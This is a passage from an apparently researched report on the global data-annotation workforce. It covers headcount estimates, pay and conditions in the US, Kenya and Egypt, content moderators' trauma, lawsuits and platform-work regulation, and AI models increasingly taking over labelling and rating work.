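The count also depends on how data work is defined. *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), by China's state-backed telecoms research academy CAICT, distinguishes a narrow data annotation industry, which labels raw data, from a broad one that also filters, cleans and inspects it. *Data Work in Egypt* uses an even broader definition that includes people paid to like posts and watch videos, because their clicks train recommendation systems.

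### The American estimate

The most detailed national estimate comes from the Oxford Economics study that Scale AI commissioned in 2025. It estimated that American data annotation provided nearly 200,000 "earning opportunities" in 2024, meaning people doing the work as contractors, adjusted for those who use several platforms. The annotation companies also had about 9,000 full-time jobs of their own. Their suppliers, and the shops and services where all these people spend their pay, accounted for the equivalent of another 25,000 full-time jobs.

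The 200,000 figure is based on Scale AI's own data. Oxford Economics combined that data with an estimate of the size of the whole American market, but published neither the data nor the formula. Presumably it worked out how many contractors Scale AI had per dollar of business and applied that ratio to the rest of the industry.

Estimates of the market's size vary widely. Oxford Economics added up the revenue that annotation companies report and got $8.2 billion worldwide in 2024, which it considers conservative because some large companies don't report this revenue separately. Estimates from several market-research reports averaged $15.1 billion. Those reports put the American share at about a third, which implies an American market of $2.7–5.0 billion. Oxford Economics used the midpoint. If headcount is proportional to market size, the same method gives 140,000 to 260,000 people.

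Scale AI's ratio may also be unusual. A platform with many occasional contractors has more people per dollar than a firm with full-time staff. Some of the revenue in the American market may also pay people in other countries. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) mentions Kenyans who labelled data for a platform called Remotasks without knowing that Scale AI owned it. Oxford Economics doesn't explain how it kept such workers out of the American total.

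Scale AI paid for the study and benefits from a high estimate. Its announcement, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), gives the figure of nearly 200,000 but also describes the industry as creating opportunities for "tens of thousands of people".

### Converting people into full-time jobs

In the study's survey, the 914 Outlier workers reported how many hours a week they usually spend on the work, including preparation.

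| Hours a week | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Under 5 | 14% |
| 5–9 | 16% |
| 10–19 | 24% |
| 20–29 | 24% |
| 30–39 | 14% |
| 40 or more | 9% |

If we take the middle of each band, and 40 hours for the top one, the average is about 19.5 hours a week. At that rate, 200,000 people work as many hours as about 97,000 people on a 40-hour week.

This is close to a maximum because it assumes that everybody works all year. Data work comes in projects, and the 200,000 probably include people who worked for a few weeks and left. If the typical person worked for half the year, the total would be about 49,000 full-time equivalents. The survey probably missed many less active people, since Oxford Economics sent it by email in October 2025 and answering was voluntary.

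Revenue provides a separate check. If contractors earn $20 an hour, a full-time year is 2,000 hours and all American revenue goes to contractors, it would pay for 67,500 full-time equivalents at the low estimate of the market and 125,000 at the high one. The 97,000 figure falls inside that range, but companies don't pay out all their revenue, so the range is too high under these pay and hours assumptions.

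The industry's direct contribution to GDP, which Oxford Economics put at $2.1 billion, sets a tighter limit. That sum has to cover contractors' pay, the salaries of the 9,000 employees, profits and taxes. Even if contractors received all of it, it would pay for only 52,500 full-time equivalents at $20 an hour. Divided among 97,000 full-time workers, it would be less than $11 an hour, which is implausibly low for a workforce in which 84% of those surveyed have degrees. So either the 200,000 work fewer hours in a year than the survey suggests, or there are fewer of them. The true figure is more likely to be around 50,000 full-time equivalents than 97,000, and it could be lower still.

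Among those surveyed, 23% held a full-time job, 12% a part-time job, and 15% were self-employed outside the gig economy. If the same shares hold for the 200,000, 100,000 of them would count as employed without any data work, so this work adds to their hours but not to the number of people employed. For another quarter, the only other work was freelance. The remaining quarter or so, about 52,000 people, were mostly students, retired people and full-time carers.

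The 25,000 jobs in supply chains and local spending are weaker evidence of job creation. Oxford Economics calculated them with an input-output model, which traces spending from one industry to the next. The figure is gross, so it doesn't account for what the same people and money would otherwise have been doing. An annotator who buys groceries with money from Outlier might have bought them with money from another job. The model would give a similar figure for any industry of this size, so the figure doesn't show what AI in particular has added.

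The estimate is also two years old. Oxford Economics expects the market to grow by about 25% a year, and if the headcount grew as fast, it would be about 310,000 in 2026. But that growth rate comes from a 2022 forecast for data annotation tools. Headcount also doesn't have to grow with revenue, since a client who replaces ten picture labellers with two doctors may spend just as much.

### Hundreds of millions of gig workers

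The worldwide figures people cite are far larger. Du and Okolo write that the World Bank estimates there are between 150 and 430 million data labourers. The figure of 150 million data workers that Casilli mentioned to Arets seems to come from the same source. But the World Bank counted everyone who does online gig work, including designers, programmers and translators. *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers* (Casilli, 2023) correctly describes this work as a mixture of freelancing and small tasks.

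The World Bank reached its two totals, 154 million and 435 million, by different methods. For the lower one, researchers collected the number of registered workers on each platform they could find. About 40% of platforms published no figure, so they used a model to predict it from website traffic. Then they divided by 1.83 to allow for people registered on several platforms. They also used traffic to estimate that 52 million of the 154 million were active, although the conclusion of the same chapter gives 60 million.

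For the higher total, the researchers used an online survey that appears when people mistype a web address or land on a disused site. Of the 7,015 people in 17 low- and middle-income countries who completed it, 956 had done some online gig work. This included anyone who had done short online tasks in the past 12 months, even for a single evening. The researchers extended the results to other countries in proportion to web traffic. For North America they added 22 million, half of an older estimate of registered users in the United States, Britain and other European countries.

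They also tested the survey against Vietnam's official labour force survey, and against a figure for the Philippines based on Vietnamese proportions. For people whose main work was online, the results roughly agreed. When they included everyone, the survey's estimate was more than four times as high. So 435 million is probably much too high even as a count of gig workers.

Kässi and colleagues estimated that there were 163 million freelancer profiles in 2020, nearly half of them on three general freelance marketplaces. Only about 19 million had ever led to a job, and 5 million had led to at least ten projects or $1,000. They divided the 19 million by 1.83, which gives about 10 million people. They then meant to multiply by 1.21 for shared accounts, which would give about 12.6 million, but they print 8.5 million, so they seem to have divided instead.

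Data work is a small part of this market. Companies spent about $1.9 billion on online freelancing in 2013 and $0.1 billion on microwork, the small tasks that include most platform data work, according to research that the World Bank cites. Freelancers earned an average of $7.60 an hour and data workers $3.30, according to International Labour Organization figures in Casilli and colleagues. At those rates, microwork would account for about a tenth of the hours worked. A tenth of the World Bank's figure of 52 million active workers is roughly 5 million people. This is a rough estimate, because the spending figures are from long before ChatGPT and microworkers may each work fewer hours than freelance designers.

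Hours also differ between countries, so American hours can't be used to convert a world headcount into full-time workers. Egyptian platform workers average 12.3 hours a week, according to *Data Work in Egypt*, so 1,000 of them work as many hours as about 308 full-time workers. At the American average, the figure would be 487. Nearly half of the Egyptian workers have another job, and almost two thirds of those jobs are full-time. In Venezuela, Casilli and colleagues found that platform work was the main source of income for three quarters of the people they surveyed, and that many did it full time.

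### Company claims and national counts

Companies' own numbers are the easiest to find, but they are hard to use because they can include people who registered and never did any work. Clickworker has reported 4.5 million registered workers. Kässi and colleagues found that on an average platform only 5% of registered users had ever done any work, which for Clickworker would mean about 225,000 people.

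The newsletter AI for Social Impact reports that Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, has over 30,000 contractors and pays them more than $2 million a day in total, or about $67 each. If they earned $50 an hour, that would be 40,000 hours of work a day, or 5,000 people working eight-hour days. Mercor's headcount would then be about six times its full-time equivalent.

Revelio Labs' *How many employees does DataAnnotation Tech have* gives an outside estimate that DataAnnotation Tech, another supplier, grew from 2,396 people in 2023 to 15,146 in June 2026. The growth is more informative than the level, since such estimates depend on whether people publicly name the company as their employer, and contractors with a main job elsewhere often won't.

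Some published figures for company size are plainly wrong. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, by Pidoux and colleagues, lists Africashore, a firm that employs African data workers, as having 3,047,956 employees. That is more than Walmart employs worldwide.

China comes closest to an official count. In July 2026 the National Data Administration said that seven pilot cities for data annotation employed about 140,000 people in the work, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). Guizhou, a province that contains none of those cities, had over 10,000 annotators by December 2025, according to Huanqiu, a Chinese news site. The administration has since announced 32 more pilot cities, according to 高's *我国将在32个城市部署第二批数据标注先行先试工作* (2026). The government probably started with places that already had a large industry, so scaling the 140,000 up to all 39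 cities would likely overstate the total.

The Chinese figure has weaknesses too. Officials want the industry to grow, and Xinhua doesn't explain how they counted or whether they used the narrow or broad definition. But the figure seems to be a count of people with jobs rather than accounts. If most of them work full time, seven Chinese cities do more data work than the whole United States.

The available figures for India, Kenya and the Philippines don't count data workers specifically. Casilli and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that Indians made up 16% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but that is a share of one platform, which has since lost ground to competitors. For Kenya, the World Bank has only a combined estimate from its internet survey of 17.5 million online gig workers in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The Philippine industry association's total of 1.68 million workers includes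 everyone who answers phones or processes claims, and doesn't show how many label data.

| Figure | What it counts | Method | Value as a count of data workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140,000, seven Chinese cities | People employed in annotation | Official, method unpublished | Fair, but covers part of one country |
| 200,000, United States | Contractors during 2024 | One company's data scaled up to the market | Fair as an order of magnitude |
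| 15,146, DataAnnotation Tech | People linked to one company | Workforce database | Useful for growth only |
| 30,000, Mercor | Contractors | Company claim, reported second-hand | Weak |
| 4.5 million, Clickworker | Registered accounts | Company claim | Very weak |
| 17.5 million, three African countries | Online gig workers | Internet survey | None |
| 154–435 million, world | Online gig workers | Platform data; internet survey | None |

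### How many people the market could pay

The size of the market sets a limit on all these figures. Even the high estimate of $15.1 billion a year would come to $98 each for 154 million data workers, or $35 each for 435 million.

The high estimate may be too generous. The *Data-for-AI Report* from Slator, a market-research firm, puts the world market at about $9.3 billion in 2026, including licensed data as well as labelling. At Slator's growth rate of 18% a year, the market would have been about $6.7 billion in 2024, less than Oxford Economics' low estimate.

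The next table shows how many full-time equivalent workers Oxford Economics' two market estimates could support if every dollar went to workers. The hourly rates are the $20 used earlier, the International Labour Organization's average for data workers and the average in the Egyptian survey.

| Average hourly pay | Market of $8.2 billion | Market of $15.1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 205,000 | 380,000 |
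| $3.30 | 1.2 million | 2.3 million |
| $1.22 | 3.4 million | 6.2 million |

The bottom row is unrealistic, because about a third of the market is American and data workers there earn far more than those in Egypt. Suppliers also keep part of the money. In the American study, pay, profits and taxes together came to about 55% of revenue. But market estimates leave out people AI companies employ directly, and probably most social media moderators.

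Allowing for all this, the data work that companies buy from suppliers probably amounts to between a few hundred thousand and about two million full-time equivalents worldwide. The total is unlikely to be much below 200,000, since the seven Chinese cities and the United States alone come close to that. Most platform workers do it part-time, so the number of people is larger, probably several million.

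## Pay and conditions of data workers

Governments don't publish wage statistics for these several million people, so researchers rely on small surveys, interviews and the few documents that workers can get. Each study recruited people through a union, a research group or a platform, and how they were recruited affects their answers.

Suppose that 300 of a platform's 1,000 workers have had a serious dispute over pay. The platform emails everyone a survey, and 20% of the workers without a dispute reply, but only 5% of those with one, some of whom have left. About 10% of the replies mention a dispute. A union then shares its own survey in workers' chat groups, and 10% of the workers with a dispute reply, compared with 2% of the rest. In that survey, 68% of the replies mention a dispute. Both organisations report their results accurately, but neither result matches the true share of 30% because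 workers with and without disputes replied at different rates.

### Pay and unpaid time in the United States

TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors of Google's parent company, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Fifteen of them also gave interviews. The union tested the questions on its own members, posted the survey on social media and shared it through workers' networks. The largest groups of respondents worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

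The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. That was above the 2025 federal poverty line for someone living alone ($15,650) but below the line for a family of three ($26,650). A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

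Part-time employees, 45% of the sample, had a median wage of $14.60 an hour, while full-time employees and independent contractors earned about $21. Part-time staff at outsourcing firms therefore account for much of the low overall figure. Kirn Gill II, an interviewee who rates Google search results for Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state minimum was $13.75. The minimum was about to rise to $15, and he expected Telus to let him go rather than pay it.

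These hourly rates leave out a lot of unpaid time. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they got paid for waiting. Someone who works 29 paid hours at $15 and waits eight unpaid hours earns $435 a week, or $11.76 an hour, well below Missouri's minimum. Over half of the contractors had done unpaid training, and 53% of all respondents had taken unpaid tests to qualify for work they might not get.

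Time limits can cut pay further. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, described two-hour tasks that paid nothing unless the worker provoked an AI model into breaking its rules before time ran out. For someone earning $20 an hour, failing one such task in four would cut average pay to $15 an hour. A Telus rater described getting five minutes' pay to check YouTube videos that could last three hours.

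Workers can also lose their income without warning. Of those surveyed, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of these received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months and got what looked like an automatic reply from support before a friendly manager restored the account. Only 14% of respondents thought their employer had made the required standards completely clear.

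The survey is small, and its report contains some errors, such as giving the share of contractors as both 19% and 23%. Only 21 contractors reported a usable wage, so their median wage is a rough guide. The $15 figure comes from 137 people and is more reliable, but it covers only workers a union could reach.

### Contracts and wages in Kenya

African studies have reached mostly former workers. For their mapping project, Pidoux and colleagues wrote a questionnaire with the African Content Moderators Union, which sent it out through its network. Of the 81 people who answered, 67 were unemployed, and nearly all those who gave a location were in Kenya. The researchers don't claim that the group is representative.

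Of the 58 people who answered the question about pay, 47 had earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. (The article's text gives 42, apparently because it omits the five people who earned under $100.) Of 61 people, 27 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 said they had worked more than eight. Fifteen had contracts of under three months, 14 of them at the outsourcing firm Sama, and seven had no contract.

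A second study with the same union checked such accounts against employers' own documents. The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. It can protect people elsewhere if their data pass through Europe. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five former moderators use this right against Sama, which has offices in the Netherlands, and Teleperformance, which is based in Paris. The process took from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance once sent a broken link to a request form, and it never gave one of the workers a contract.

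Teleperformance paid one worker 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month, about $230, and another 36,000 shillings, for weeks of 45 to 48 hours. Sama paid two moderators 40,000 shillings each plus an allowance of 20,000, about $460 in total. For a 45-hour week, this pay works out at about $1.20 to $2.40 an hour. The lowest salary was about twice Nairobi's lowest legal minimum wage, which from 2022 was about 15,200 shillings a month for a general labourer, but all were well below the Kenyan average of roughly 77,000.

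Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of salary for meeting targets that the contracts didn't specify. Sama gave one worker a one-year contract, then renewed it twice for a year, then for a week, then for three months. Its confidentiality agreements lasted for five years after a worker left. They covered information about the company's operations and employees so broadly that they could stop people discussing their hours and performance standards, which union organisers need to know about.

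Only four workers received a contract or letter of appointment. Employers usually give everyone in a role the same terms, so the documents probably apply to many more people than those who requested them. They support the questionnaire's findings of low pay and short contracts, but they can't show how often Sama renewed a contract for a single week.

### Platform pay in Egypt

Egyptian platform workers earn an average of 2,793 pounds ($59) a month from data work, according to *Data Work in Egypt*. The country's minimum wage is 7,000 pounds ($147) a month, but platform workers spend only about 12 hours a week on data work. They earn an average of $1.22 (about 58 pounds) an hour, compared with $1.01 for the average Egyptian and about 34 pounds for someone who works 48 hours a week on the minimum wage.

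The hourly rate is reasonable by local standards, and the main difficulty is getting enough hours. A worker who found 48 hours of tasks a week at the average rate would earn about 12,000 pounds a month. Nearly half have another job, so some don't want more hours. But 51% of the women and 38% of the men check for new tasks more than once a day, and three quarters of respondents say they depend on platforms to pay their bills.

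Earnings varied widely around the average. Almost half of respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month, while 4% had earned more than $300. Getting paid can also be slow and costly. One worker's earnings from Microsoft's UHRS platform stayed with the supplier Clickworker for 39 days before moving to PayPal, and reached the worker's card at the start of the next month. Another 120 people used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to receive money that platforms owed them.

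| Workers | Pay | Local comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US part-time employees | $14.60 an hour | Missouri minimum of $13.75 in 2025 |
| Teleperformance moderators in Kenya | 30,000–36,000 shillings a month | Lowest Nairobi minimum of about 15,200; national average of about 77,000 |
| Sama moderators | 60,000 shillings a month with allowance | The same |
| Egyptian platform workers | 2,793 pounds a month for 12 hours a week | Minimum of 7,000 for a full-time month |

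Where workers live affects their pay. Silva reports that Fairwork, a research project that scores digital platforms on labour standards, found that workers in poorer countries have substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they do the same tasks for the same client equally well.

### Disturbing material

Some data workers view violent and abusive material so that other people don't have to. In the American survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could refuse or move to another project, but 11% expected to lose their job if they didn't sign. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying thought that refusing such tasks might leave them with no work. In the survey, 62% said their employer provided no mental health support, and 1% said it limited the time they spent on such material.

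Of the 63 people who described their problems in the African questionnaire, 54 mentioned high emotional stress and 47 a lack of psychological support. Employers hadn't always warned them. Sama gave one worker a job description that presented the role as customer service and mentioned "reports of potentially abusive content", but not traumatic images or the risks of seeing them.

Medical evidence comes mainly from a Kenyan court case. Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 people who had moderated Facebook content for Sama and diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in 81% of them. The moderators' lawyers filed the results in December 2024. The standard American diagnostic manual lists repeated exposure to traumatic material at work, even on a screen, as a possible cause of the disorder.

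All 144 moderators had joined a claim against the companies, and people with bad symptoms are more likely to sue, so the 81% rate of serious illness doesn't apply to moderators in general. They also weren't compared with similar Kenyans in other jobs. Still, about 117 of them had a serious illness, nearly all from one employer's operation, which is hard to explain by selection alone.

Some people who train chatbots have to work with disturbing content, because a model needs examples of what it should refuse to produce. Pidoux and colleagues cite an investigation by Time magazine, which reported that Kenyans at Sama earned less than $2 an hour for classifying such content for ChatGPT. A contractor working on Google projects for GlobalLogic described queues of tasks involving mutilation, suicide and the sexual abuse of children. She said her colleagues had to ask a supervisor before leaving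 such a task.

The Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers research their own workplaces, helps explain why people accept this work. It includes accounts of outsourcing firms that sought out refugees and of Kenyan firms that recruited in slums, according to a summary by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. In Germany, some migrants' contracts are tied to their residence permits, so someone who complains and loses the job may also lose the right to stay.

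Such accounts show how an employer gets power over people, which a questionnaire can easily miss, but not how common these practices are. Researchers at ADM+S found a similar pattern among data workers who took the job because of disability or pregnancy, or because they had just graduated and couldn't find anything else. Some companies recruit through local government schemes for disabled people, who are less likely to quit.

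### What Scale AI's contractors report

The Oxford Economics survey of 914 Outlier users, which Scale AI paid for, found much more positive views. Of those surveyed, 94% said the extra income drew them to the work, and 91% cited the flexibility to fit it around other commitments. The money helped 87% to cover living costs, 48% to save and 31% to pay medical bills.

Oxford Economics invited people at random, which is better than sharing a link on social media, and its sample is nearly six times as large as the union's. But it doesn't report how many people it emailed, so nobody can tell whether its 914 respondents are typical. Besides the less active users, it probably missed many people whose accounts Outlier had suspended. The African questionnaire has the opposite bias, since most of its respondents had lost their jobs.

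The two American surveys also asked about different things. Oxford Economics, which wrote its questions in consultation with Scale AI, asked who the workers were, how they saw their roles and what they valued about the work. It had them rate how far they agreed with statements, for example that flexibility had drawn them to the role. Respondents tend to agree with statements put to them, and a worker who likes choosing her hours can still think the pay is too low. The union asked about waiting time, suspensions and sensitive content, so its results would naturally be more negative.

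Scale AI made the survey results sound rosier in its summary by writing that contributors use the money to "offset lifestyle costs". The option that 87% chose was "covering rising living costs and/or recurring costs", which would include rent. Asked what they would do without the work, 93% said they would look for another way to earn, 39% would cut their spending and 13% would take on debt.

Outlier advertises more than 900,000 verified experts and says it has paid out over $600 million since it began, or about $670 per person. Many of those people may never have done a task, in which case active workers earned more on average. Even so, only a small minority of the 900,000 can have made a living from the platform.

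Workers in all these studies were well educated. In Egypt, 70% had at least a bachelor's degree. Financial necessity was the main motive for 83% of the Egyptian workers, and many also wanted to work from home. Many respondents to the American union's survey wanted to keep their jobs if pay and conditions improved, because they valued remote work and flexible hours. A third of the respondents to that survey reported a disability, as did a fifth of the contractors in Scale AI's survey.

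Data work can be flexible and still have poor conditions. A parent who can't afford childcare, or someone too ill to commute, may have no other way to earn. They may value the work highly but have little power to demand better terms, so their accepting the pay doesn't show that it is fair.

The surveys can't establish how common suspensions and unpaid hours are among platform contractors, and only the companies have the records that could. Scale AI has conceded that improvements were needed. In *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors*, it announced more detailed payment information, more choice of projects and a support team four times as large, and attributed these changes to contributors' feedback.

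### What workers have won

Workers who share an employer have made the clearest gains. In 2023, after a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union, people who rated Google's search results got a raise from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, Accenture staff who worked on Google's help pages negotiated a union contract that guaranteed remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay. It also banned software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements.

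Such gains may not last. Some of the raters worked for Appen, and Google ended its contract with Appen the year after the pay rise. Google gave efficiency as the reason, and the timing alone doesn't show that higher pay was the cause. Silva cites media reports that in September 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed people working on Google's AI products who had complained about pay and conditions. In January 2026, workers in Dublin who train AI for Meta through a company called Covalen went on strike for union recognition and better wages.

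Platform contractors find it harder to organise, because they rarely know one another and a platform can close their accounts. An Egyptian worker recalled that people who complained together about a lower rate "took a ban". In response, workers have set up groups on Facebook and WhatsApp, where they share information about tasks and payments. Turkopticon, an organisation of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, has campaigned successfully for improvements on that platform.

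Kenyan workers have formed two organisations, the Data Labelers Association and the African Content Moderators Union. The five union officers who took part in the research had all worked for Sama or Majorel, which later became part of Teleperformance. They believe they lost their jobs because of their campaigning. Some lost them when a client project moved from Sama to Majorel shortly before their contracts ran out, so the companies could describe this as an ordinary end of contract.

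Outside pressure has had mixed results at Sama. After Fairwork assessed its Kenyan and Ugandan operations, the company made 24 changes to its policies. Its score rose to 5 out of 10 in 2023, then fell to 3 in the next assessment. Fairwork has scored four of the 30 suppliers that Silva linked to the largest technology companies, and all four scored below 5. Two guaranteed the local minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organise. Appen told SOMO that it has since introduced rates at least equal to local minimum wages. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas".

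### Lawsuits over who the employer is

In Kenya, the main legal question is whether moderators can hold the client responsible as well as the outsourcing firm. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook content at Sama, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and more than 180 other moderators began a case the following year. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024. The court allowed the cases to continue but didn't decide whether Meta was the moderators' employer or owed them compensation.

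American lawsuits are mostly about whether contractors are really employees. Contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injuries at work. Workers sued Scale AI in California in December 2024 and January 2025, and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that the companies had wrongly treated them as contractors and underpaid them. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Britain who signed up with Outlier to earn money before starting a PhD, and reports accusations of wage theft across the industry.

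California law generally treats a worker as an employee unless the company can prove three things: that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business of the same kind. A bakery that hires a plumber can easily prove all three. A company that sells labelled data would struggle to prove the second for the people it hires to label it, even if they choose their own hours. But many platforms require workers to settle disputes in private arbitration, so even a strong claim may never lead to a public ruling.

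Privacy law offers another route. In October 2026, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*. Noyb alleges that Outlier tracks workers unlawfully, demands intrusive biometric checks and hasn't honoured their requests for data. Regulators have yet to rule. If the complaints succeed, suspended workers may find it easier to learn why they lost access.

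### New rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It requires them to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A person must also make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Both rules could matter a great deal to an Outlier contractor in Paris, but they don't protect a contractor in Cairo who does the same tasks, because the directive covers only work done in the EU.

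In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted Convention 193, a global standard on platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation as well as taxi driving and deliveries, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. They must put it into their own laws and take steps to ensure that platforms classify workers correctly. Some rights, including the rights to organise and to a safe workplace, also apply to contractors.

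Neither measure was designed for workers like the Kenyan moderators, who already had employment contracts. They complained about low pay, contracts of a few weeks or months, and violent material they hadn't expected. A ruling on employment status would change none of this. Limits on short contracts, compulsory psychological care and client liability would address these complaints more directly.

Enforcing such rules in one country could also push work into another. Much of the work needs only a computer and an internet connection, and suppliers depend on a few large clients that can move a project within months. Silva warns that this puts pressure on governments to weaken protections to attract investment. The pressure would be smaller if buyers had to meet the same standards wherever their suppliers operate. Amazon says its supply chain standards apply to all suppliers, but Silva found no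 sign that it checks working conditions when it vets the data work firms it recommends to customers. It does check their cybersecurity and whether their staff have signed confidentiality agreements.

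## Whether AI can replace the people who train it

Better pay and legal protection would do little for data workers if AI took over their work. AI already does some of that work. If it ends up doing most of it, data work jobs will have offset lasting job losses elsewhere for only a few years.

### How a model takes over rating

Developers can use a language model instead of people to make the comparisons in human feedback training. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers wrote a list of principles, and a model judged which of two answers fitted them better.

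Suppose a user asks how to read an ex-partner's email. One answer gives instructions and the other refuses. The developer shows a language model both answers and a principle that favours the less harmful one. If the language model gives the refusal a 95% probability of being better, the reward model trains on that probability as it would on a person's choice. In Anthropic's experiment, the language model judged harm, but people still judged helpfulness.

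Some training needs no rater, because a model that writes a program can learn from whether the program runs. Nobody has such a test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to define good work, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It follows a former marketing writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on a project run by Mercor. They spent hours on each task, writing questions that chatbot users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria.

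A model can then apply the criteria to as many answers as the developer likes. If an accountant spends five hours on a task and a model uses the criteria to mark 10,000 answers, that marking would take a person 833 hours at five minutes an answer. Few developers would have paid for all those hours, so most of them don't represent lost jobs. But the developer now needs the accountant instead of raters for that task.

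### Human and machine labels compared

In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli compared ChatGPT with crowd workers, people who do small tasks on open platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Both sorted tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance. ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average, judged against labels from trained annotators. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of what a crowd worker's label cost.

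*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared the cost of having people and a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, label TikTok comments for hate speech. The researchers paid people $416 to label 5,000 comments. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28, which would have cost about $2,160 at the human rate. Someone still had to write the guidelines that both the people and the model used.

The price of AI labelling depends heavily on the model. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowd workers marked what each text praised or criticised, such as good food or slow service, for a combined £0.41 per text. The researchers estimated that a model on their own computers would cost at most a quarter of a cent per text, while GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, would cost about 36 cents.

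| Task | Human cost per item | Model cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets and news, 2023 | About 9 cents | Under 0.3 cents |
| Hate speech on TikTok | 8.3 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Praise and criticism in texts | £0.41 for three people | 0.25 to 36 cents |

Cheap labels help only if they are good enough. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. If they agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), kappa was 0.872 between people, 0.794 between people and the best model, DeepSeek's R1, and only 0.530 between people and a small model. R1 was released in January 2025, so current models would probably do better.

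A model drafted each transcript, and people checked the drafts. The whole process took about 24 hours, compared with an estimated 69 for fully manual work. The annotators still had work, but clients would have to order nearly three times as many transcripts to keep them equally busy.

Models also have trouble with the work that people find difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how often models agreed with human annotators with how often the annotators agreed with one another. The two rates were close, and both were lower on less clear-cut tasks. Crowd workers agreed with the annotators less often on every kind of task. Crowd workers also disagreed with one another more about texts on which the models disagreed, so a company could use disagreement between models to choose the few texts worth sending to people.

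Some of the crowd workers' errors come from carelessness. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people and models decided whether "they" meant one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowd workers but still pay them, which raised the price of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number of labels from local students cost $68.75. Based on the study's prices per correct label, the students were right about 81% of the time and the crowd workers about 69%. Cheap, anonymous labelling therefore faces more competition from AI than careful work does.

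### Data workers who use chatbots

Crowd workers can also hand their tasks to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of the Mechanical Turk workers who summarised research abstracts for them had used a language model.

OpenAI has dismissed contractors for using AI while reviewing ChatGPT conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), which relays an investigation by the technology site 404 Media. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, but nobody has published a count.

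Suppose three people rate each answer, the majority decides, and a third of all raters secretly copy the verdict of the same chatbot. In about 26% of cases, at least two of the three will be copying, so the chatbot will decide the label. In those cases, the developer pays for three human opinions when it could have bought the chatbot's for a fraction of a cent.

Tech Times UK links this to model collapse, the loss of quality that researchers have found when models train repeatedly on text written by models. Machine ratings are less risky than machine-written text, and developers use them on purpose. But developers check those ratings against human judgments, and if some of the human judgments secretly come from a chatbot, the check can miss the chatbot's mistakes.

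OpenAI's projects employ people to look for such cheating, a new task that AI has created. Reviewers watch for repetitive wording, too many dashes and unusually fast work. Their guidelines forbid AI detection software as unreliable, and forbid telling workers why they are suspected of using AI. An honest worker with a formulaic style could lose the job without learning why.

### Layoffs and a closed platform

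In August 2025, GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people who rated and rewrote answers for Google's AI products, according to Goreja (2025), who cites Wired. The cuts affected specialists as well as general raters. Google had begun building a team of "super raters" in 2023, who needed a master's degree or a doctorate. Wired saw internal documents suggesting GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a Google system to rate answers automatically, according to a summary on Slashdot, a technology news site.

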